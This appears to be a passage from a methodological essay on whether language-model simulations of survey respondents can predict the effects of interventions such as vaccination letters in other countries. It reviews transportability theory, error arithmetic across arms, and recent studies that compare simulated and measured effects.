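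*A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) encountered this problem in experiments that offered small loans to poor households. It used results from six countries to predict the effect on household revenue in a seventh, Bosnia and Herzegovina. Six countries allow at most five independent comparisons, but the analysis had to account for nine country-level terms, built from features such as interest rates, loan sizes and how lenders promoted the loans. At least four combinations of these terms therefore remained undetermined. Recruiting more households in the same six countries would make each result more precise without adding a comparison.

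#### Effects that did carry over

Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, repeated four well-known international relations experiments in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. They fixed their analysis in advance and used the same design in every country. The results generalised well for all four experiments. The researchers think this is because the treatments affected different kinds of people in much the same way. If nearly everyone responds alike, the mix of people in a country has little influence on the average effect.

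The ministry can look for the same sign in its own trial, but the result is discouraging, because effects of 12 and 2 points are far from uniform. The replications also used a looser standard of success than the ministry needs. The researchers checked whether an effect was statistically significant and in the expected direction, so effects of 5.0 and 9.0 points would both pass. The participants were judging foreign-policy scenarios in a survey, where local prices and clinics have no influence.

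Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, distinguish simulated people who resemble a population from those who react to a treatment as that population would. They consider international relations experiments a useful test bed partly because the effects have been so stable across countries. That makes sense for testing whether a model predicts the usual direction of an effect. But because these effects vary little between countries, a model could do well on such experiments without being able to tell in which country an effect would shrink.

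### Whether anyone has the necessary knowledge

In 2018 the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright raised a general objection to applying a randomised trial's result elsewhere. Such trials are attractive largely because researchers don't have to know what else causes the outcome. They lose that advantage when they apply the result in another place, because they then have to know which causes the two places share. Pearl and Bareinboim's theorems assume this knowledge, and Deaton and Cartwright doubt that researchers often have it.

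In a commentary, Pearl welcomed their attack on the special status of trials, but argued that calling for background knowledge isn't enough without a formal way, such as causal diagrams, to state it and work out what follows. Pearl and Bareinboim need only a diagram for their transport formulas, not a fully specified model in which every equation is known. They also argue that no approach can get causal assumptions from non-experimental data, so an analyst who avoids diagrams has to make the same assumptions without writing them down.

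Pearl's reply means the ministry has to know whether the survey answer reflects trust in the same way in both countries, and whether anything else would make people with equal trust respond differently to the message. It doesn't also need to learn why people trust the authority, or how much each of a hundred influences changes vaccination.

Deaton and Cartwright seem to have the stronger case, though, on how often anyone can answer such questions. Surveys nearly always record age, education and income, but adjusting for them wasn't enough even between laboratories that followed the same script. A diagram shows the ministry that its estimate depends on the missing square at vaccination, but someone still has to find evidence for leaving that square out.

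Some of this evidence may already exist. If the authority in the target country has sent other letters, such as invitations to cancer screening, its records show who attended. Silent trust becomes more plausible if people there who say they distrust the authority follow those invitations nearly as often as everyone else, while people who say the same in the source country mostly ignore them. Interviews with a few dozen people about how they decide whether to follow official advice could also help, even though they would add almost nothing to a model's descriptive fit.

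### Knowing how the treatment works

The epidemiologist Anders Huitfeldt and co-authors criticize selection diagrams for leaving out something analysts sometimes know. This is nearly the opposite of the objection from Deaton and Cartwright, who doubt that analysts know enough.

The equations behind a standard selection diagram can take any form, so if two countries differ in some unmeasured cause of death, the analyst has to put a square on death and the transfer fails. Doctors nevertheless apply trial results to patients with different baseline risks by assuming that the effect stays constant on some scale, such as the difference between two risks or their ratio. In an aspirin trial reanalysed in *Testing Effect Homogeneity and Confounding in High-Dimensional Experimental and Observational Studies* (2026), for example, the share of patients who were dead or dependent on others after six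 months ranged from 32% to 80% between countries.

Huitfeldt and co-authors looked for conditions under which an effect stays constant on a particular scale. A standard selection diagram can't show these conditions. They concluded that such diagrams may not help researchers think about why effects differ, and that relying on them might mean discarding useful ideas along with bad ones.

Russian roulette is a case where the right scale is obvious. A player spins a revolver with one bullet in six chambers and pulls the trigger once, so the risk of death is one in six. Suppose a trial measures how playing once affects mortality over a year in a country where 1% of people would have died anyway, and someone wants to know the effect in a country where 20% would have.

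To live through the year, a player must survive both the revolver and all other causes of death, and the chamber that comes up doesn't depend on the player's health. The probability of surviving the year is therefore 5/6 × 0.99 = 82.5% in one country and 5/6 × 0.80 = 66.7% in the other.

| | Baseline mortality 1% | Baseline mortality 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality if everyone plays | 17.5% | 33.3% |
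| Difference in mortality | 16.5 points | 13.3 points |
| Ratio of mortality | 17.5 | 1.7 |
| Odds ratio | 21 | 2 |
| Ratio of survival | 5/6 | 5/6 |

Only the ratio of survival is the same in both countries. An analyst who applied the first country's difference in mortality to the second would overstate the effect there by about 3 percentage points, and one who applied the ratio of mortality would predict an impossible death rate of 350% among players.

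With the mechanism known, the target country's effect follows from its baseline mortality b\* alone:

P\*(death | do(play)) − P\*(death | do(not play)) = (1 − b\*) / 6

Descriptive data on the target country do help here, and so could a model that estimates them well. If a model put baseline mortality at 26% instead of 20%, the formula would give an effect of 12.3 points instead of 13.3, so a six-point error in baseline mortality would change the estimated effect by only one point.

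Carlos Cinelli and Pearl replied to Huitfeldt and co-authors, using the examples Huitfeldt and co-authors had given. They agreed that a standard selection diagram doesn't justify these transfers. They argued that this is because the transfers depend on a restriction on the outcome equation that the analyst hasn't yet stated. In Russian roulette, the restriction is that a person dies if either the bullet or something else kills them. Once the analyst adds the restriction, the result follows from the structural model.

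They also argued that analysts still need the diagram to avoid generalising too far. If the target country plays with five-chamber revolvers, a square belongs on the bullet, and baseline mortality is no longer enough. The problem is subtler if some players reach hospital in time. Better hospitals would save more people who are shot and more who fall ill, so revolvers would tend to be less deadly in a country with low baseline mortality. The survival ratio would then differ between the countries, which a diagram can show with arrows from hospitals to both causes of death.

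This seems to settle most of the dispute. Huitfeldt was right that an analyst who uses only the standard diagram discards useful knowledge, and Cinelli and Pearl showed that the same framework can incorporate it.

The ministry knows much less about how its message works than people know about how a revolver works. In the source trial, the message raised vaccination from 40% to 52% among people who trust the authority. It may have persuaded one in five of the 60% who would otherwise have stayed away. If so, in a country where 70% of trusting people already get vaccinated, it would persuade one in five of the remaining 30%, an effect of 6 points. If the message instead adds the same number of percentage points in both countries, the effect there would be 12 points. If it multiplies the vaccination rate by 1.3 in both, the effect would be 21 points.

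Applying the "one in five persuaded" figure to both countries requires two assumptions that hold automatically in the revolver example. The first is that the message puts nobody off vaccination, but the ad that lowered clicks in Taiwan shows that messages can backfire. The second is that the people who would otherwise remain unvaccinated are equally persuadable in both countries. Where 70% already get vaccinated, the rest may be the most determined refusers, in which case even an estimated gain of 6 points, one in five of the remaining 30%, would be too high.

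The source trial can help somewhat if it includes groups with different starting rates. Suppose the message raises vaccination by 12 points in a region where 40% get vaccinated without it, and by 6 points in an otherwise similar region where 70% do. That would fit persuading one in five of the people who would otherwise go unvaccinated, and count against the other two scales. A trial in which every group starts at 40%, like the one in the 5.0-or-9.0 example, fits all three scales equally well.

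## Comparing simulated effects with measured ones

Assumptions about trust, scales and hidden causes are hard to check one at a time. Someone who wants to use the model might prefer to simulate interventions whose effects researchers have already measured and see how far off the simulated effects are. The usual hope is that a model that describes people well will also predict these effects well.

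Some arithmetic shows how much that hope is worth. An experiment has two groups, called arms: the treated arm gets the message and the control arm doesn't. Write e₁ for the model's error in the treated arm, meaning its simulated average minus the real one, and e₀ for its error in the control arm. Then

simulated effect − true effect = e₁ − e₀

Suppose 40% of people get vaccinated without the message and 45% with it.

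| | Control arm | Treated arm | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 40% | 45% | 5 points |
| Model A | 42% | 42% | 0 points |
| Model B | 60% | 65% | 5 points |

Model A's estimates are never more than 3 points off, which would count as an excellent fit, but a ministry that relied on them would cancel a campaign that works. Model B is 20 points off in both arms and would fail any test of descriptive fit. Its estimate of the effect is still correct because the two errors cancel when one arm is subtracted from the other.

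Fit does matter if the analyst can check it in both arms, because the error in the effect can't exceed the two errors added together:

|e₁ − e₀| ≤ |e₁| + |e₀|

Model A's errors in the two arms are +2 and −3 points. Because they have opposite signs, the model misses the effect by the full 5 points. To estimate a 5-point effect to within 2 points, the analyst would need to know that the model is within about 1 point in each arm.

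A good fit in the control arm does not guarantee an accurate simulated effect. A model that correctly puts vaccination at 40% without the message could give any figure from 0% to 100% with it, so its simulated effect could be anywhere from −40 to +60 points. The ministry has only control-arm data to check the model against, since everyone in the target country is effectively in the control arm. A developer who fine-tunes a model on an ordinary survey has the same problem. The training prompts never mention the message, so the loss is the same whether the model's simulated effect would be reasonable, zero or too large.

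The measures researchers usually report give an even weaker guarantee. Mean absolute error is only an upper bound on the error in an arm's average, so a model with a mean absolute error of 25 points in each arm could miss the effect by as much as 50 points or get it exactly right. Pooling the arms can hide the problem altogether. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, give the example of a model that scores one group δ/2 too high and another group of equal size δ/2 too low. Its average error is zero, but it gets the difference between the groups wrong by δ. They also cite a simulation in which predicted labels were 90% accurate, yet the regression estimate was off by about 30% and its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

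Model B isn't good enough for every purpose, though. Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Causal*, consider a simulator adequate only if its outcome rates approximate the real ones both with and without the intervention. One quantity they want from it is the share persuaded among people who wouldn't otherwise act. If the message puts nobody off, that share is

1 − (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)

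where p₁ and p₀ are the vaccination rates with and without the message. The real share is 1 − 0.55/0.60, or about 8%. Model B's is 1 − 0.35/0.40, or 12.5%. An analyst who carried "one in eight persuaded" over to a country with a different vaccination rate would be wrong there, even though Model B's 5 points were right.

### When the errors cancel

Perkowski, whose 2025 framework Hullman and colleagues summarise, states the condition under which a simulated experiment gets the average effect right. Suppose the model simulates each person twice, once in each arm, and

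simulated answer = real answer + ηᵢ + β + noise

Here ηᵢ is the model's bias about person i, which is the same in both arms. The bias β depends on the arm, with β₁ for treated and β₀ for control. Subtracting one simulated answer from the other removes ηᵢ, however large it is. The simulated effect is then correct if β₁ = β₀, which Perkowski calls the Treatment-Invariant Simulation Assumption. Model B satisfies this assumption and Model A doesn't.

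In a second version, the two biases multiply instead of adding. For example, the model might overestimate how dutiful older people are, and more so when the prompt mentions a letter from the authorities. The condition is then that ηᵢ(β₁ − β₀) averages to zero over the population. This holds if both arms have the same bias, or if the model's errors about individuals average to zero.

An ordinary survey can't test whether β₁ = β₀, because it has no treated arm. In Gui and Toubia's simulations, the customers changed along with the price, which is one reason to doubt that the two are equal. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) even calls an LLM-simulated experiment an observational study in its subtitle.

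Laudy (2026), in *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, writes down what an analyst has to assume in order to get from one arm to the other. A digital twin here is a simulated copy of a person that the analyst can place in either arm. Laudy measures fit by the largest gap between the simulated and real cumulative distributions, which for a yes-or-no outcome is just the difference between two percentages. If that gap is at most ε in both arms, and outcomes lie between a and b, the average effect is off by at most

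2ε(b − a)

The two-arm bound also applies when the analyst can check only one arm. Laudy then assumes that the gap in the other arm is at most ε + δ, where δ is an extrapolation penalty. Laudy calls this "transportability across arms", which differs from Pearl and Bareinboim's transportability between populations. If the ministry finds that its model is 2 points off on the target country's current vaccination rate, the simulated effect could be off by up to 2 + (2 + δ) points, and the ministry can't estimate δ from the target country's data.

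Laudy expects δ to be small when the two conditions are similar, as with two doses of a drug, and large when the treatment is unlike anything the simulator has encountered. On this view, δ would be smaller for a new wording of a reminder that people already get every autumn than for a country's first official letter about vaccination.

Laudy also proposes three checks. Two of them are to compare the model's fit in the two arms wherever both exist, and to compare simulated effects with the results of a randomised trial. The ministry could do both with the source trial, but it would then have to assume that the model's bias works the same way in the target country.

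The third check is a placebo test, which uses two conditions known to have the same effect on people. For instance, the ministry could tell the model that half of its simulated citizens got a letter about bin collections. If their vaccination rate is 3 points higher than the other half's, mentioning a letter has itself changed the simulated people's behavior. A model that passes could still mispredict the effect of a letter about vaccines. According to Laudy, no simulator based on a language model had yet passed the framework's full series of tests for any causal question.

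### Eleven interventions in 62 countries

Li and Ji ran the largest test of whether descriptive fit goes along with accurate effects in practice. They used an experiment by the International Climate Psychology Collaboration in which 59,508 people in 62 countries were randomly assigned to one of 11 interventions or a control group. In one intervention, people were told that 99% of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming. In another, they were asked to write a letter to a child who would read it in 25 years. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action. For the action measure, people could do up to eight rounds of a task, each of which counted as planting a tree. Li and Ji put all three outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100.

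Li and Ji described each participant to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The description covered age, gender, country, education, possessions, social status, politics and the participant's estimate of the share of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing warming. For participants in a treated arm, the prompt also included the intervention text. Li and Ji then compared the simulated answers with the real ones, and the simulated effects with the measured ones. Their benchmarks were an ordinary regression and LASSO, a regression that shrinks the influence of weak predictors.

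| | Response error | Effect error | Effect error: belief | Effect error: policy support | Effect error: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 23.0 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| LASSO | 23.7 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.3 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 5.9 | 14.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 24.5 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 16.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 26.1 | 9.1 | 12.5 | 6.5 | 8.4 |

In predicting people's answers, the language models' errors were on average 1.07 times as large as the regressions' errors, but in predicting effects they were 2.10 times as large. The gap varied by model and outcome. Gemini was nearly as accurate as the regressions on policy support, while Claude was nearly as accurate on action but much less accurate on belief.

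A model's fit to survey responses also did not show in which countries its effects were accurate. The rank correlation across countries between response error and effect error was only 0.10, and it ranged from −0.04 to 0.22 for particular models and outcomes. For GPT, Chile, China and Portugal were the only countries among both the ten with the smallest response errors and the ten with the smallest effect errors. Two lists drawn at random would share one or two countries.

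#### Choosing a prompt by its fit

The most worrying result for the ministry concerns the choice of prompt. Li and Ji compared several prompts using only the control group, as an analyst would have to before anyone had tried the intervention, and selected two for further testing. One, called few-shot prompting, gave the model the real answers of six similar people. The other asked the model to reason step by step from a person's values to their beliefs, then to their sense of obligation and finally to an answer.

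Few-shot prompting gave the best fit for all three models but made the simulated effects less accurate in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome. Claude's error on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points, and Gemini's rose from 16.4 to 36.7. The reasoning prompt made the effects more accurate in 8 of the 9 combinations and reduced the overall error to between 5.4 and 5.8 points, although its fit was sometimes better and sometimes worse than the basic prompt's. Across all 18 changes, larger gains in fit tended to go with larger losses in accuracy on effects (correlation −0.52, 95% interval −0.79 to −0.07).

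The six people in each few-shot prompt came from the same country and arm as the person being simulated. The prompts therefore included real answers given in that country after the intervention, which the ministry could never provide. The model still did worse.

Better prompts also improved fit more in richer countries, by 0.6 to 2.0 points for members of the OECD and countries with more internet access, less inequality or better English. Li and Ji found no similar pattern in the accuracy of simulated effects. A better fit in a rich target country is therefore no reason to expect a more accurate effect estimate there.

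#### Attitudes and behaviour

Vaccination is an action, and Li and Ji's models had the most trouble with actions. Among the real participants, belief in climate change was almost unrelated to action, with a correlation of 0.11. Among GPT's simulated participants, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt, 0.49 with few-shot prompting and 0.75 with the reasoning prompt, even though the researchers asked for each outcome separately. GPT seems to predict people's actions partly from their beliefs.

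Li and Ji also rewrote three of the interventions to test what influenced GPT's responses. One rewritten text said that 99% of scientists attribute warming mainly to natural cycles. This cut the model's overestimate of the effect on belief by 4.5 points, as expected if its responses depend on the text's argument. Changes in the simulated effects on action had no consistent relation to what the texts argued. Telling the model that behaviour usually changes less than attitudes reduced the error on action by 2.1 points for one intervention, made almost no difference for another and increased it by 8.1 points for the third.

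The tightened link can't explain all of the error on action, however, because the reasoning prompt tied action to belief most closely yet produced the most accurate effects. Li and Ji attribute only part of that error to the link. They think the rest arises because the models don't capture how a particular intervention changes what people do.

#### Two replications

Li and Ji repeated the analysis on two other climate experiments. One tested six ways of protecting people against climate disinformation, with 5,948 people in 12 countries, and the other tested two messages about the scientific consensus, with 14,837 people in 27 countries.

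| Experiment | Prompt | Response error | Effect error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation, 12 countries | Basic | 28.1 | 26.5 |
| | Few-shot | 21.1 | 19.3 |
| | Reasoning | 29.7 | 4.3 |
| Consensus, 27 countries | Basic | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| | Few-shot | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| | Reasoning | 11.5 | 2.9 |

In both experiments, the prompt with the worst fit gave the most accurate effects, and in the first the difference was very large. But few-shot prompting reduced the errors in both fit and effects there, so choosing a prompt by fit doesn't always make the effects less accurate. The other main result, that models with similar fit had twice the effect error, didn't replicate. The language models were worse than the regressions on both measures in the disinformation experiment and about as good on both in the consensus experiment.

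### How far to trust these numbers

Measured effects are themselves uncertain. Spreading 59,508 people over 62 countries and 12 conditions leaves about 80 in each arm per country. The difference between two groups of 80 has a standard error of

SD × √(2/80) ≈ 0.16 × SD

where SD is the standard deviation of people's answers. Li and Ji don't report it, but their response errors allow a rough estimate. If errors follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 1.25 times the mean absolute error. For belief, that gives 1.25 × 15.3, or about 19 points. The standard error is then 3.0 points, and a measured effect will on average lie 2.4 points from the true one.

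The same calculation gives an error of 2.2 points for policy support. Action doesn't follow a bell curve, but its standard deviation must be between roughly 40 and 50, which gives an error of 5.0 to 6.3 points. Even someone who knew every true effect exactly would have an average error of 3.2 to 3.6 points across the three outcomes.

The regressions scored 4.3 and 4.4, so noise probably accounts for most of their apparent error but not most of the language models'. If noise and real errors are independent, removing the noise would leave an error on belief of about 2 points for the regressions and nearly 9 for the language models. The true gap is therefore probably much wider than twofold.

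Noise weakens the correlation of 0.10, but only extreme noise could hide a strong one. Even if nine tenths of the variation in effect error between countries were noise, the corrected correlation would be only about 0.10/√0.1, or 0.3. Noise could also have inflated the correlation, because in countries where people's answers vary a lot, individuals are harder to predict and measured effects are less precise.

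The finding about differences between countries is weakened the most. Country accounted for about 1% of the variation in response error but 12% to 16% of the variation in effect error, which Li and Ji take to mean that accuracy on effects varies more from place to place. But all 11 effects in a country share one control group of about 80 people. If those people happened to be unusually worried about the climate, every measured effect in that country would be too low, and the models would appear to do badly there.

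The regressions raise another problem. Li and Ji describe their training in two ways, and the difference matters:

- In the methods, they train a separate regression for each arm. The regressions then learned from people who had received the intervention, which is exactly what the ministry lacks.
- In the supplement, they fit the regressions to people from all 12 conditions together, using demographic information. A regression that doesn't know who received what gives similar people the same answer in every arm, so its predicted effects are close to zero. Its error of 4.4 is then roughly what anyone would score by assuming that no intervention works.

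All three language models did worse on the second description than a prediction of no effect, even with the best prompt. The study doesn't show whether this was also true for the first description.

Finally, the three models were small and are well behind the best models of late 2026. Li and Ji also didn't fine-tune them, so their study tests personas in a prompt, not a model trained on a survey. The two-arm arithmetic holds for any model, but the errors in the two arms might be more alike with a larger or fine-tuned one.

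A rule of thumb can't correct simulated effects because the direction of the error is too unpredictable. Li and Ji's models overestimated some effects on attitudes and underestimated some on action. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* used GPT-4o-mini to predict how often a typical user would click on alternative news headlines from thousands of online experiments. The simulated differences were only 39% as large as those measured in people, so a 5-point effect would shrink to about 2 points.

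### Newer models acting out classic experiments

In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) used newer models and scored only whether an effect had the right direction, which is an easier target. Their test, REFLEX, has 30 tasks based on classic social science experiments on topics such as cooperation, reputation and voting. Each model did every task in two ways. In the first, it read a description of the experiment and predicted the direction of the effect. In the second, it played the participants, who acted over several rounds and saw only what a real participant would see. The researchers compared the outcomes of two simulated conditions that used the same simulated people and differed in one factor.

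The score is the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the wrong direction, so random guessing gives about zero. GLM-5.3, the best of eight models, scored 0.847 when predicting and 0.453 when simulating. Its simulated effects went in the right direction in about 20 of the 30 tasks and the wrong direction in about 6, and there was no effect in the other 4. The other seven models scored between 0.140 and 0.307 when simulating, and all eight did better when predicting.

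Zheng and colleagues explain how a model can reproduce people's beliefs accurately and still produce the wrong effect. Suppose an intervention raises the share of people who think cooperation pays from a quarter to three quarters, and that people cooperate only if they think it pays. A model might reproduce those beliefs perfectly in both arms but always cooperate, perhaps because its training made it agreeable. Cooperation would then rise by 50 points among real people and not at all in the simulation. Accurate survey answers about beliefs in both arms wouldn't reveal the error, because the two-arm bound covers only the outcome the analyst has checked. For the ministry, a model that correctly simulates how a letter changes people's trust could still be wrong about the letter's effect on vaccination.

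Simulations can make further errors when people react to each other. In a second example, each simulated person chooses each action exactly as often as real people do, in every round and under both conditions. But showing one person the other's choice makes real people coordinate more and simulated people coordinate less, so the simulated effect on coordination has the wrong sign.

The results are at least consistent with this account. The researchers graded each task from 1 to 4 by the number of stages between the intervention and the outcome, and models were less likely to get the direction right on tasks with more stages. This pattern appeared only where the model had predicted the direction correctly, which suggests that knowledge is lost between stages. Average scores were lowest for tasks about networks and communication (0.011) and highest for tasks about markets and reputation (0.533).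 A letter that persuades its reader directly should be easier to simulate than a campaign that works because neighbours talk about it.

The researchers tried to supply the missing knowledge by giving GLM-5.3 its own prediction before the simulation. Its score rose from 0.453 to 0.520, which is within the margin of error. Rewording the general instruction to play a role, without changing its meaning, produced scores from 0.220 to 0.593, so an analyst could get a good or poor result from the same model depending on how they happened to word the instruction.

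The comparison probably favours direct prediction over simulation, because the experiments are classics and a direct question lets the models use anything they may have read about the results. Each task also relies on the direction found in a single study, and some of those studies might not replicate. The simulated participants came from one common pool with an average age of about 30, which doesn't match the people in the original studies. Because REFLEX doesn't compare countries, it can't show whether a model would detect that an effect shrinks or reverses in a particular place. Its two tasks suggest that asking a model for the effect may work better than simulating the people, but asking relies on the model's knowledge of earlier experiments, not on its fit to a survey.

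### A fair test of the claim

Neither Li and Ji nor Zheng and colleagues tested what the ministry wants to know: whether a model fitted to one country's survey can predict an intervention's effect in another. The test needs an experiment that researchers ran in the same way in many countries, such as the climate experiment, and would go like this:

1. Choose one country as the source and fine-tune the model on its survey answers, leaving out all data from the other countries.
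2. Simulate both arms in each of the other countries and record the effects.
3. Compare them with the measured effects there.
4. Repeat with every country as the source.

The model's error means little unless it is compared with the errors of simpler methods. The ministry could assume that the message has no effect, copy the source country's effect unchanged, or reweight that effect to the target population, as in the trust example, where 9.0 points became 5.0.

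Each comparison rules out a different way for the model to look accurate without being useful. A model that has learned only that such messages usually help a little may beat zero, but it is unlikely to beat a well-measured source effect. A model that beats the unchanged source effect may only be accounting for the target country's older population, which reweighting does more simply and openly. Jin and colleagues found that reweighting didn't reliably bring estimates closer to the truth, so the test should include both the unchanged and the reweighted effects. If the model can't beat the better of the two, the ministry should use the source trial without the model.

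Noise in the target countries doesn't make this comparison unfair. For any prediction made without the target country's experimental data,

average squared error against measured effects = average squared error against true effects + sampling variance

and the last term is the same for the model and its rivals. Noise in the *source* country does matter. Suppose true effects on belief average 2 points and vary between countries with a standard deviation of 1 point. Predicting zero everywhere gives a typical error of √(2² + 1²), or 2.2 points. Copying an effect measured with 80 people per arm gives √(1² + 1² + 3²), or 3.3 points, so the source trial would look useless only because it was small. With 2,000 people per arm, the error would be about 1.5 points. Real source trials can be far larger than that, as the Danish one was. A test that used the climate experiment's small national samples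 would therefore make the model's rivals look weaker than they are.

The researchers should also fit several models and rank them by how well they reproduce the control group in each held-out country, before looking at any effects. If the best-fitting models also have the smallest effect errors, descriptive fit is a useful guide to effect accuracy after all. Li and Ji made this comparison across prompts, and this test would repeat it with the kind of model the ministry would use.

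The experiment's results must not have been public when developers trained the model. Hullman and colleagues say that test results can be generalised to new cases only if there is no such leakage. The climate experiment appeared in 2024, so a recent model may have memorised which interventions worked. A new experiment would avoid this, preferably one that records what people do. A test on climate beliefs alone would not show the ministry how well the model predicts vaccination, since Li and Ji's models made larger errors on action than on belief in two of three cases, and a smaller error in the third.

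## Forecasting effects from knowledge of earlier experiments

The ministry could skip the survey fitting and ask a model to forecast the message's effect from the trial reports in its training text, as it might ask an economist who knows the field well. This is the strongest case for using a model, and the evidence for it improved considerably in 2026.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer, 2026) covers 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 answered as simulated Americans in each arm, and the differences between arms gave the simulated effects. These correlated strongly with the measured effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier working paper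 with 476 effects, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85, and 0.90 for unpublished studies that couldn't have been in the model's training text. In the 2026 version, the correlation also stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted by the training cutoff.

But GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, as Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary. Correlation doesn't reflect this, because doubling every forecast leaves it unchanged. Suppose three messages raise vaccination by 1, 2 and 5 points, and a model forecasts 2, 4 and 10. The correlation is perfect, but the forecasts miss by 1, 2 and 5 points, as far as a forecast of no effect would. The ministry could use them to pick the best message but not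 to decide whether that message is worth its cost. This also helps reconcile the study with the poor results of Li and Ji, who measured the size of the errors.

Halving the forecasts would fix them in this example, but the right correction depends on the kind of experiment. In Spotify's test on news headlines, the simulated differences were already too small, so halving them would have increased the error.

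The researchers also tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once, as the Danish trial did with its nine letters. The correlations were lower for the megastudies, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Ranking nine versions of a letter is probably harder than telling a strong treatment in one experiment from a weak one in another.

Survey experiments mostly measure what people say. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used 276 field experiments from leading economics journals, many of which measured what people did. They described each experiment to a model and asked it to choose between the real conclusion, its reverse, and no relationship. GPT-4o chose correctly for 78% of 1,261 conclusions. Random guessing would score 33%, but a guesser who assumed that published conclusions are rarely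 "no relationship" might get close to 50%.

The errors were concentrated in particular conclusions. Chen and colleagues asked the model each question 20 times, and report that it was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. The ministry therefore couldn't repeat its own question and use changes in the answer to find out whether it was one the model consistently got wrong. The researchers linked the failures to topics such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, but their regressions on topic and tone explained less than 8% of the variation in accuracy.

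#### Forecasting the size of an effect

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked models to forecast the sizes of effects as well as their directions. The models read the registered plans of the studies, nearly all of which were randomised, and had no internet access. Vivalt compared the forecasts with results first released in 2026, after the models' cutoffs. The full sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

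The errors are in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome. If 40% of people get vaccinated, the SD is √(0.4 × 0.6), or 0.49, so 0.1 SD is about 5 percentage points.

GPT-6 Astra has a cutoff at the end of April 2026, so its results come from the 862 questions in 21 papers released from May onwards. Its median error was 0.053 SD, compared with 0.082 SD for always forecasting the average effect in the other papers. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for the other papers' average and 0.040 for a forecast of no effect. Some of this error is noise in the measured results. Where Vivalt could subtract the noise, the mean squared error was 0.015 for Astra and 0.032 for the other papers' average.

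The models also gave ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the six models contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, while those from the oldest, GPT-5.1, did so 65% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so the width gives some indication of which forecasts to distrust. The forecast effect sizes were much closer to the measured ones than GPT-4's had been. A line fitted through Astra's forecasts and the measured effects had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would mean that the forecasts were neither too large nor too small overall.

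For the ministry, a median error of 0.053 SD would be about 2.6 percentage points of vaccination, and Astra's mean error of 0.098 SD would be about 4.8. The low-trust and silent-trust accounts differ by 4 points, so a forecast this accurate would help a little in choosing between them but wouldn't be decisive. But the effects in these papers were fairly large, typically around 0.2 SD, and errors may be smaller for a letter with a modest effect.

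Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, suggest a useful way to express such accuracy. They ask how many human observations an ordinary statistical model would need in order to predict as well as the language model. With American household data, the answer was about 20 for hourly wages and about 600 for home ownership. A similar calculation works for Astra. The squared error of a trial with n people in each arm is on average

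2/n

in SD units, which equals 0.0145, Astra's figure before rounding, when n is about 140. By this measure, a forecast is worth about as much as a trial with 140 people per arm. That is valuable if the alternative is a guess, but tiny next to the Danish trial's 960,000. A few badly forecast papers account for much of the average, so most forecasts are worth more than this.

Before using a model, the ministry would probably look at earlier trials of similar messages. Vivalt therefore compared the forecasts with predictions from an older collection of studies of development programmes. A meta-analysis predicted each new study's effect from the other studies of the same intervention and outcome. These predictions had a mean squared error of 0.095, but the effects in that collection were larger than those the model forecast. After Vivalt scaled them down to match, the error was 0.035. Astra's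 error of 0.021 is lower, but with only 21 papers the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

The number of papers matters more here than the number of questions, because two papers, one about news subscriptions in Brazil and the other about admission to nursing homes, supply 594 of Astra's 862 questions. Vivalt therefore gives every paper equal weight.

### Which countries the record covers

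Ashokkumar and colleagues' archive is entirely American. Vivalt's is broader and, judging by the studies' titles, includes Brazil, India, Kenya, Peru, Sierra Leone, Ukraine and the United States. Vivalt reports errors by paper, not by country, and a breakdown by country would show little because most countries have only one or two papers. A poor forecast for Kenya, for example, could be due to the country, the intervention or the outcome. In Astra's sample, the studies whose titles place them in India and Ukraine contribute one question each.

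*Simulating Public Opinion* describes a test much like that of Chen and colleagues, with 319 field experiments, and mentions lower accuracy in non-Western contexts. This hints that location matters, but the remark is secondhand and comes without figures.

*EconCausal* (2025) is closer to the ministry's problem because it tests whether models can predict an economic finding in one context from a related finding in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 90.6% of the 415 main pairs, but on only 82.2% of 101 pairs whose target papers appeared after August 2025. The model may have memorised some of the older findings. The two sets also contain different kinds of papers, and other models' scores didn't consistently fall, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

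None of these tests shows whether a model lowers its forecast for a country where the intervention works less well. A model could do well in Vivalt's test by using information about what tutoring or cash transfers usually achieve, without any information about Sierra Leone. Researchers could easily measure how much the forecast depends on the country by changing the country's name in a registration, as Cao and colleagues did with survey questions. To find out whether the forecast changes in the right direction, they would need results from the same experiment in both countries.

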